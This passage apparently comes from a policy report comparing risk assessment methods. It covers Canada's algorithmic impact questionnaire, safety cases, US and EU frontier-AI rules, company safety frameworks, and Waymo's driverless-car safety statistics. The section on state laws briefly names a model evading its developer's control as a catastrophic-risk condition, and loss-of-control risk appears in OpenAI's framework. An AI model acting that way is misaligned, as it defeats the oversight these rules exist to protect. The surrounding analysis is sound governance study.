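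The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has looked for ways to improve compliance. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed, as a new requirement, that an assistant deputy minister sign a report before each launch confirming that the system meets the Directive. An earlier consultation paper, the Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, listed peer review and the timing of the AIA's release among the challenges. The government then added new measures on peer review in 2023.

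Peer reviewers are the main check on whether the answers are right. They compare the answers with the system's documentation and confirm the impact level, but they don't have to reproduce the system's outputs. If they find errors that require a new assessment, they should pause until the department has dealt with them. The department selects the reviewers and may pay them, though it has to manage any conflict of interest. Reviewers can recommend changes but can't stop a system. The assistant deputy minister who considers their report before launch also runs the program that wants to use the system. The Ministry of Defence team that accepted the Nimrod safety case was in a similar position to the assistant deputy minister.

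### How the score differs from a safety case

| | Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Safety case with a numerical objective |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Percentage of the maximum points | A stated harm, such as deaths or dollars per year |
| Probability | No estimate needed | Estimated from tests, records, models or expert judgement |
| Burden of proof | The department reports the risks it knows of | The developer has to show that the system is safe enough |
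| Scope | One automation project, with scheduled reviews | One system version, with stated users, safeguards and period |
| Evidence | Answers, with documents on request | Evidence linked to each claim |
| Consequence | A set of duties | A conclusion on whether the risk is below the limit |

A score of 49.3% means that the answers earned 58% of the risk points and that the department then subtracted 15% of that figure. It is not a 49.3% chance of harm. Two benefit systems could have the same answers and score even if one wrongly refused one eligible applicant in ten and the other refused one in 10,000. A higher error rate would change the score only if it led the department to change an answer.

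The assessment's burden of proof differs most clearly from a safety case's when information is missing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. A department therefore gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But the rule is lenient on risk questions, because a department that hasn't checked for a risk gets the same points as one that has checked and found the lowest level. In a safety case, failing to check would count against the developer. A peer reviewer may catch the gap, but a low score puts a system in Level I, which doesn't require peer review.

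No score prohibits a system. A department could use even a system with all 169 risk points, which would be at Level IV, if Treasury Board approved. A low score means only that the department has fewer duties, not that the remaining risk is acceptable. Putting the required measures in place doesn't lower the score, and the department must complete a new assessment to change the level. The AIA therefore has no separate figure for residual risk that a decision-maker could compare with a limit.

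Officials tried to address part of this problem in the 2024 review by proposing a list of unacceptable uses, separate from the AIA, that would apply regardless of a system's score. Their examples included inferring people's emotions to judge their skills, and police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. They also proposed asking departments whether a system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeds its potential impacts. This comes closer to asking whether the risk is worth taking, though a department could answer without measuring effectiveness or impacts. AIGS Canada, an advocacy group for AI governance and safety, went further in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and recommended mandatory safety cases, with safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power.

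### One benefits system under both methods

The disability benefit system scored 49.3% on the AIA. To write a safety case for it, the department would first have to choose a harm and set a limit on it. Suppose it decides that no more than 500 eligible people a year may go without payment for over 30 days because of a wrongful refusal. The safety case would cover the current version of the software, used for this benefit for one year, with 60,000 eligible applicants.

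The department tests the software on 2,000 past applications from people who were eligible, and it wrongly refuses 40 of them, or 2%. Staff who handle complaints are expected to correct 70% of wrongful refusals within 30 days, which leaves 30% uncorrected. The expected number is:

60,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 360 people a year

This is below the limit, but a reviewer should ask how reliable the two percentages are. With 40 errors in 2,000 applications, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%, which would give 486 people. If staff also corrected only 60% of the errors in time, the number would be 648, which is above the limit. The conclusion depends as much on the complaints office as on the software, so the department needs evidence about both. One defeater for the 70% figure would be that some people don't know they can complain.

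The department can also convert an estimate of the number of people harmed into money and use it to judge further safeguards. If each of the 360 people loses $3,000 on average, the yearly loss is about $1.1 million. A second team of reviewers that cost $300,000 and halved the number of cases would prevent $540,000 in losses. Under the British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, the department should hire the team even though the system already meets its limit. The AIA score doesn't allow this comparison because nobody knows what a percentage point is worth in dollars.

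However, this calculation can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 6,000 of the eligible applicants are blind, and the software wrongly refuses 6% of them, or 360 people. If the total number of wrongful refusals is still 1,200, the rate for everyone else is about 1.6%, so blind applicants are almost four times as likely to lose a benefit they are entitled to. The estimate for the whole population doesn't change. A careful developer would add a separate limit for each group, but the calculation doesn't show that one is needed. The AIA includes questions about how the system performs for different groups and how it affects equality, dignity and privacy. A safety case that counted only deaths would leave all of these out.

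The AIA also has practical advantages. A department can complete it before the software exists, when there are no error rates to put into a safety case, and it is probably much cheaper than a full safety case like the Nimrod's. Because every department answers the same questions and publishes the results, outsiders can compare systems and dispute particular answers, whereas safety cases are often partly secret. Scores from different years are harder to compare. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* described an early version with about 60 questions, and the Secretariat has adjusted the scoring as it added more, so 49% on an early assessment isn't quite equivalent to 49% today.

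A government could first use the questionnaire to identify systems that deserve closer examination, and departments would then write safety cases for only those systems. This would limit the cost, but a system with a misleadingly low score would not get a safety case. The rule on unknown answers would therefore have to change, at least for the risk questions.

### Putting a score into a safety case

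*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and proposes reusable templates for safety cases. One of its short examples combines the two methods. An organisation sets a risk threshold of 0.25 for a system that analyses processes. Testing and field data give the system a risk score of 0.18, and the organisation accepts it for deployment because the score is below the threshold.

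The example has a limit and evidence, as a safety case should, and it leads to a decision, which an AIA score does not. But neither the estimate of 0.18 nor the limit of 0.25 has a unit. If 0.18 is the expected number of minor errors a year, the system may be very safe. If it is the probability that a single decision harms someone, almost one decision in five does so. The estimate is below the limit in both cases, so a reader can't tell what risk the organisation has accepted. The example also gives no reason for choosing 0.25 and no margin of error. If the estimate could be wrong by 0.1, the true value might be 0.28, which is over the limit.

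Lee and colleagues include most of the missing parts in a fuller template for threshold decisions. Developers using it define each measure, justify the limits, state in advance how they will combine the results, and carry the uncertainty in each measure through to the total. An organisation that copied only the short example would skip these steps, which give the threshold its meaning.

Their case study of government tenders uses an observable quantity, inconsistency between reviewers. Normally two human reviewers score each bid. In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them, and the developers compared the two arrangements on 200 synthetic tenders. Inconsistency was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the AI. There was no correct answer to measure against, so Lee and colleagues claimed only that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. Consistency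 is weak evidence of fairness, because two reviewers can agree and still treat a bidder unfairly.

Lee and colleagues applied the pilot's 5% acceptance limit to two different quantities. They defined the marginal risk as the inconsistency of the new arrangement minus that of two human reviewers, which was −0.2 percentage points, but in describing the statistical test they compared the limit with the new arrangement's inconsistency alone, which was 2.8%. The pilot passes on both measures, but a later version might not. An inconsistency of 7%, for example, would exceed a 5% limit on the inconsistency itself but pass a limit of 5 percentage points on the increase over two human reviewers.

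## Deaths and dollars as thresholds in AI laws and company rules

The American state laws on frontier AI, unlike Canada's questionnaire, define danger by the amount of harm. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. None of the three laws sets a probability of such a disaster above which a developer must hold a model back. The European Union's code of practice lets developers set that limit themselves, and none of the twelve companies in a December 2025 assessment had published a figure.

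### How the state laws define a catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm on this scale in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

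- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude large harms that accumulate over many smaller incidents. A model that stole $1 million on its own in each of 2,000 separate incidents would cause $2 billion in losses without reaching the threshold, though a calculation of expected losses would count all of it. The threshold does cover an incident that seriously injures 51 people, even if nobody dies.

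The threshold for the number of people changed while the bill was before the legislature. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version set it at more than 100, with the same $1 billion threshold for damage.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed the amendment that introduced it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the amended text, published by the New York State Senate, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage. In July, Illinois adopted a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls virtually identical, though Illinois adds fraud to the list of crimes.

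Safety standards usually define risk by both the severity of a harm and its probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites one such standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. The state laws quantify only severity. HSE's limit for industrial sites uses almost the same death toll as the laws, 50 or more, but also sets a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year.

Suppose one developer takes "material" to mean a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and another takes it to mean 1 in 1,000,000. For a disaster that kills 51 people, the first would tolerate up to about 0.51 expected deaths a year and the second up to about 0.00005. Both could say they had applied the law's definition until a court or regulator clarified what "material" means.

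### What the laws require before release

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and its framework must describe how it sets them, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy a model.

These developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessment, its results and the role of any outside evaluators. They can publish it when they release the model, so no outsider has to see the assessment beforehand. SB 53 doesn't require a government agency to approve the risk before release.

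New York has the same reporting duty and also bars large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the supervising office's costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. The statement names the company's owners and contacts but doesn't cover the model's risks, so it is closer to a business registration than to a reactor licence.

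Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028 and examine whether the developer complies with the law. A developer with a very lenient threshold could therefore pass if it followed its own framework.

### The EU's code of practice

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice, or other means, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

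The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets stricter requirements for deciding whether to deploy a model than the state laws do. Its fourth commitment, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer to specify criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether its model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model. The commitment sets no maximum probability or death toll. The developer must also allow a safety margin, because tests can miss some of a model's abilities and the model may improve later.

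OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the framework that California requires and a public summary for the EU code. OpenAI sorts capabilities into tiers, tests which tier a model has reached, and judges the risk that remains with its safeguards in place. If that risk is above "acceptable levels", OpenAI doesn't deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough.

OpenAI builds in a safety margin by treating a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what users may get out of it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This caution is sensible, but the margin is in capability rather than probability, so a reader can't tell whether it makes a disaster half as likely or a hundred times less likely.

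OpenAI also documents why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This resembles a safety case with a stated scope and a list of defeaters. According to the framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The framework doesn't give the highest probability that OpenAI would accept.

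### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. For example, OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons begins when a model gives meaningful help to novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) who are trying to create a known threat. The third tier begins when a model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat using laboratory tools without human intervention.

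Companies use these thresholds as a stand-in for risk because they can test a model's abilities before release, for example by giving it laboratory problems or comparing novices who have access to it with novices who don't. But the risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them the safeguards would stop, and how many people would die if an attack succeeded. A model at the second tier presents a very different risk if 1,000 vetted scientists can use it than if 100 million anonymous customers can.

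Some companies state the harm they want to prevent as well, and their figures differ widely:

| Rule | People | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion |
| xAI's 2025 framework | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

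OpenAI appears twice because it wrote one framework for regulators and uses the other to define its own approach. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts at 40 times as many people and 200 times as much damage as the legal definition.

### How twelve company frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They took their criteria from practices in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups covering risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Two researchers gave the first scores, from 0% for no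 mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others reviewed them for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall but only 39% on risk analysis, the lowest of the four groups of criteria. The researchers suggest that the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet, whereas companies could borrow governance practices from banks or airlines.

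One criterion was whether a company states its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, as a combination of severity and probability. No company scored above 10%. OpenAI got 10% for defining severe harm with numbers, although it was unclear what probability of such harm it would accept. Meta also got 10%, for hoping to encourage research on measuring risks and benefits.

Verbal descriptions scored higher. Meta scored 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, while Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. No company set a firm number for its safeguards either, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

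These percentages measure how fully a document covers a list of topics. Like the Canadian risk score, they have no unit of harm, so 34% doesn't mean Anthropic's models were twice as safe as those of a company with 17%. The researchers read only the frameworks, so they could have underrated a company with good unpublished practices or overrated one that broke its promises. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

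The rankings depend heavily on the criteria. Google DeepMind scored 20% in both this assessment and AI Lab Watch's, but Meta scored 21% in this one and 5% in AI Lab Watch's. The finding about probability is more robust, since anyone can check whether a framework sets a maximum probability. Anthropic based its later decisions on the version of its policy released in February 2026, which the scores don't cover.

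### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues advised companies to derive their capability thresholds from a limit on risk. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use its model in an attack that kills more than 50 people, and estimates that ten people a year would seriously attempt one. Each attempt can then have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The company works out which test results correspond to that chance and sets its capability threshold there.

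The same example shows why Koessler and colleagues didn't want companies to rely on risk estimates directly. If 100 people a year made an attempt instead of ten, the probability of a successful attack would be about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. Reviewers can repeat a test of the model's abilities, but they can't easily check an estimate of how many people would try to misuse the model.

Under their proposal, the company still has to estimate the number of attackers when it sets the threshold, so this uncertainty remains. But it can make the estimate before it knows how a particular model will perform, and outsiders have time to dispute the assumptions.

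A threshold set this way can also become outdated. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper or attackers become more skilled, the same model presents a greater risk. A company that adopted the proposal would therefore have to repeat the calculation regularly, even if its models stayed the same. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring outside changes like these.

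### Who should set the number

Koessler and colleagues considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. The main reason to agree is that most of the people who could die in a disaster don't share the company's profits or have a say in its decision. Companies have done little to make up for this. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside guidance on it.

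Regulators have usually known less about the newest models than their developers do, and a figure written into law could be hard to correct. Regulators could divide the work as they do for chemical plants. The regulator would set a maximum probability for a given harm, the developer would convert it into capability thresholds, and independent reviewers would check the conversion. SB 53 has no procedure for dividing the work this way. It requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, but that review doesn't include the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion or the meaning of "material".

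The penalties may discourage companies from setting their own numerical limits on risk. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to follow its own framework. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep a probability below 1 in 10,000 than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". This effect is probably small, because $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered.

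California's law makes it easier to notice when a developer weakens its framework, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Before the law existed, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave the example of progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate, while the new one referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change.

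### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Marginal risk, or uplift, depends on the baseline, and several companies include other companies' models in theirs. Google DeepMind's third framework lets the company consider a model's added risk relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, though it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

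The argument for this approach is that withholding a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

The objection is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a novice using the tools of 2021 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous pathogen. Each new model raises that chance by 20% compared with the best model already available, and each developer considers the increase small. After ten releases, the chance is about six times what it was in 2021 (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2).

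A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI compares the help its models give with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, so the tenth model in the example would count as a sixfold increase. SB 53 has a similar protection. It excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model. So a developer can't use this exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

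A fixed baseline has a drawback too, because it doesn't show how much harm one company would prevent by holding back one model. Developers could report both the increase in risk over a fixed year and the increase over the models now on sale. In the example, the board would see that the tenth model adds 20% to the current risk and that the risk is already about five times its 2021 level.

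## Driverless cars: comparing expected deaths with human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, writes a safety case for its cars. Unlike a chatbot developer, it can draw on a long record of how often humans doing the same job hurt people. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with about 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance. This is still too little driving to show directly whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

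### Waymo's safety case

The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how car industry standards define safety. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes a standard under which a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This is much less definite than Eurocontrol's target level of safety, which was a number of fatal accidents per flight hour. Waymo therefore breaks the claim into acceptance criteria, each with a target that staff can check.

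The criteria cover hazards from the design of the car, such as a blind spot between sensors; from the way it drives, such as getting too close to other road users; and from running a taxi service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo applies before each release. Six of them show the range:

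| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Test conflicts that other road users start | A reference model of driving behaviour |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles, by severity | Crash rates of human drivers, adjusted for conditions |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving, stranded cars | Target rates |
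| Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the context |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual driving | A "very low" risk level, above which each issue needs review |
| Field safety | New hazards that appear in service | No fixed rate; staff can suspend the service |

Waymo compares its cars' collision avoidance with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. This is a stricter standard than the average human record, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

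The predicted crash rate combines real crashes with near misses that staff replay in simulation to see how they could have ended. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its simulated car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions are useful before there is much driving data, but they only cover crashes that humans have had, and a computer may make mistakes that no human would.

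To limit the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about, Waymo assigns the safety case to a team that neither developed nor runs the tests. The people who run the tests check the team's descriptions, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of them work for Waymo, so this process is weaker than outside review.

### The decision to deploy

Each testing method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports the results for a new release. A steering committee of senior managers uses these reports to make a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board, which decides whether to approve the release. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to relax a target after a bad result.

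The board can approve a release for certain places and weather conditions, introduce it gradually, and cap the number of miles. A cap limits the harm if the prediction is wrong. Suppose Waymo predicts 0.02 serious crashes per million miles and caps the release at 50 million miles, so the expected number is one serious crash. If the true rate is five times higher, the expected number is five before the board has to decide again.

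The board weighs the twelve results together rather than comparing one total with one limit because, according to Favarò and colleagues' 2025 paper, nobody can yet add up the risks from such different sources numerically. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though single events have blocked releases.

The paper also leaves out the targets, so that industry and regulators can first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo measures but not what results it requires. The safety case's conclusion is a judgement, even though the case contains many numbers.

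### How many miles without a death

Expected fatalities give a simple way to compare driverless cars with human drivers. If a fleet causes λ deaths per mile on average, and deaths occur independently, the probability of no deaths in n miles is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

To find the highest death rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

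A company with 10 million death-free miles can therefore rule out only death rates above about 30 per 100 million miles. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, put the American rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles, so the company's cars could still be about 27 times as deadly as the American average.

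To show parity with human drivers, 3 ÷ n has to fall to 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which takes about 272 million miles of driving. A lower human rate would require more miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gave a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require about 303 million miles, but a full year is a better basis because death rates vary with the season.

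The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published the same calculation in 2016. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it got 275 million miles, and it estimated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, it seemed impractical to get this proof before deployment. In an update on its first 170 million miles, Waymo said it was driving over 4 million miles a week, a pace that would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. Driving that far is now practical, but Waymo accumulated its miles by carrying passengers, after it had already decided that the cars were safe enough.

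Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost exactly match the requirement, but they were not free of deaths. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents for lawyers, dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. Each death raises the bar:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show parity with 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 272 million |
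| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 572 million |

At the national death rate for human drivers, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles. Even if the January 2025 collision caused the only death in Waymo's total, human drivers with that death rate would do as well by chance about one time in five. If Waymo's cars had one-fifth of that death rate, they would still have a 45% chance of at least one death over this distance.

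The result depends on which deaths count. In August 2026, a car struck a man in Dallas, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Leaving his death out of Waymo's count would distort the comparison, because the human death rate also includes deaths that somebody other than the driver caused.

The national rate is a rough benchmark. It covers rural highways, where deaths per mile are higher than in cities and Waymo's taxis have driven little or not at all, so the 272 million miles is too low. It also divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so a death in a two-car collision counts once although both cars were involved, which makes the figure too high.

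### What the crash data show

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing their rate with that of human drivers takes fewer miles. Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage online, along with the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the reductions in crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's count and treat the human rate as exact.

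| Crashes through June 2026 | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large, so the main uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair. The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, exclude motorways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo assumes that 32% of human crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the expected number would fall to about 696 and the reduction would be smaller, but still 74%.

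The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on only three crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes using police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to 91%.

An earlier, peer-reviewed version of this comparison covered 56.7 million miles and found an 85% reduction in serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares crashes of driverless and human-driven cars by type, reports that the largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The estimated benefit has persisted as the mileage has almost quintupled.

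Waymo employees wrote that study, but others have reached similar conclusions. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would typically report to the police. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

The size of the benefit in a particular city is less certain. The IIHS researchers found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, which Streetsblog USA thought might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. In Waymo's injury data, San Francisco instead has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. Waymo's injury rate there is 0.67 crashes per million miles, close to its average, while the human benchmark is 6.71, more than twice as high as in Los Angeles. Most of the difference between cities in Waymo's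 figures therefore comes from differences in the human benchmark.

None of this measures deaths separately. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result and doesn't publish a fatality rate. If its cars prevented the same share of deaths as of serious-injury crashes, they would have about 0.15 deaths for every three with human drivers. That assumption may not hold, because cars that avoid most collisions at city crossings could still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed. Quartz (2026) noted that the data come only from city roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

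The data also combine many versions of the software, whereas a safety case applies to one. If a new version were only as safe as a human driver, about half a death would be expected in its first 50 million miles. A record without deaths would therefore provide almost no evidence of its safety, and by then Waymo might already be using the next version. The board has to approve each release based mainly on tests, simulations and the record of earlier versions. Crash statistics provide a check on the safety case after deployment, but Waymo acknowledges on its data page that they don't establish whether the cars are "safe enough".

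### Whether fewer deaths are enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argued in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023) that a developer shouldn't justify deployment solely on the grounds that its cars pose less total risk than human drivers. One reason is that nobody knows the cars' death rate when a company first decides whether to deploy them. The early claim that driverless cars will save lives is therefore a forecast, and the public is harmed if it is wrong.

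Driverless cars could also reduce total deaths while shifting risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 40 of each. Total deaths would fall by 20%, but twice as many pedestrians would die, and most of them never chose to use the cars. Waymo's record so far doesn't show such a shift. Its rate of crashes that injure pedestrians is 93% below the human benchmark, and the reductions are 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But these categories are too broad to show whether children or wheelchair users, for example, benefit as much as other pedestrians.

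Koopman and Widen's third objection is about negligent driving. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't escape responsibility by pointing to years of safe driving, and they think a company shouldn't be able to either. Waymo has had faults of this sort. According to *Humanoid Liability*, it recalled its software in December 2025 after repeated school bus violations in Austin. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A car can break these rules many times without hitting anyone, so the crash rate may stay low even when the driving is obviously dangerous.

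Waymo's method already incorporates much of this argument. Favarò and colleagues cite Koopman and Widen's paper and argue that a developer needs both total statistics and standards for individual events. The twelve criteria include separate checks on traffic rules and on driving near pedestrians and cyclists. The remaining disagreement is about how much weight to give the total statistics when another check gives a worrying result.

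The main argument for relying on the total is that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that found releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. If driverless cars had driven a tenth of all miles and been 20% safer than human drivers, about 730 fewer people would have died. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human drivers' record.

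The number of deaths that delay could cause depends on the size of the fleet. Four million miles a week is about 208 million a year, over which human drivers would cause about 2.3 deaths. Delaying a fleet of that size by a year could therefore lead to at most about 2.3 additional deaths, even if its cars would never have killed anyone. For a new company with a tenth of the mileage, the maximum is about 0.2. A small fleet is therefore where delay causes the fewest deaths, and it is also where uncertainty is greatest. This favours starting with few cars and expanding as the evidence improves, as long as the company stops expanding when the results are bad.

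*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argues that even if driverless cars turn out to be safer, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. This is a good reason not to neglect other measures, but it counts against a private company's cars only if they take money or attention away from those measures.

### Who reviews the case and who can refuse deployment

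American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to accept a safety case before a driverless car goes on the road. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. In 2021, Waymo proposed that federal regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases, which would require them to write one but still let them decide whether to deploy.

In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to deploy driverless cars, and the department can suspend it. Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, had approved its cars internally, but the department suspended its permit in October 2023 after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit first.

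The United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. That authority reviews the manufacturer's evidence and can refuse approval. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can adopt into their own law even if they let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as the United States does.

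GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists what the second text requires from manufacturers: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. The law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the rules don't set a single performance figure. The safety case's top claim is again that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An approval authority, which has no financial interest in selling rides, will have to make much the same judgement as Waymo's Safety Board.

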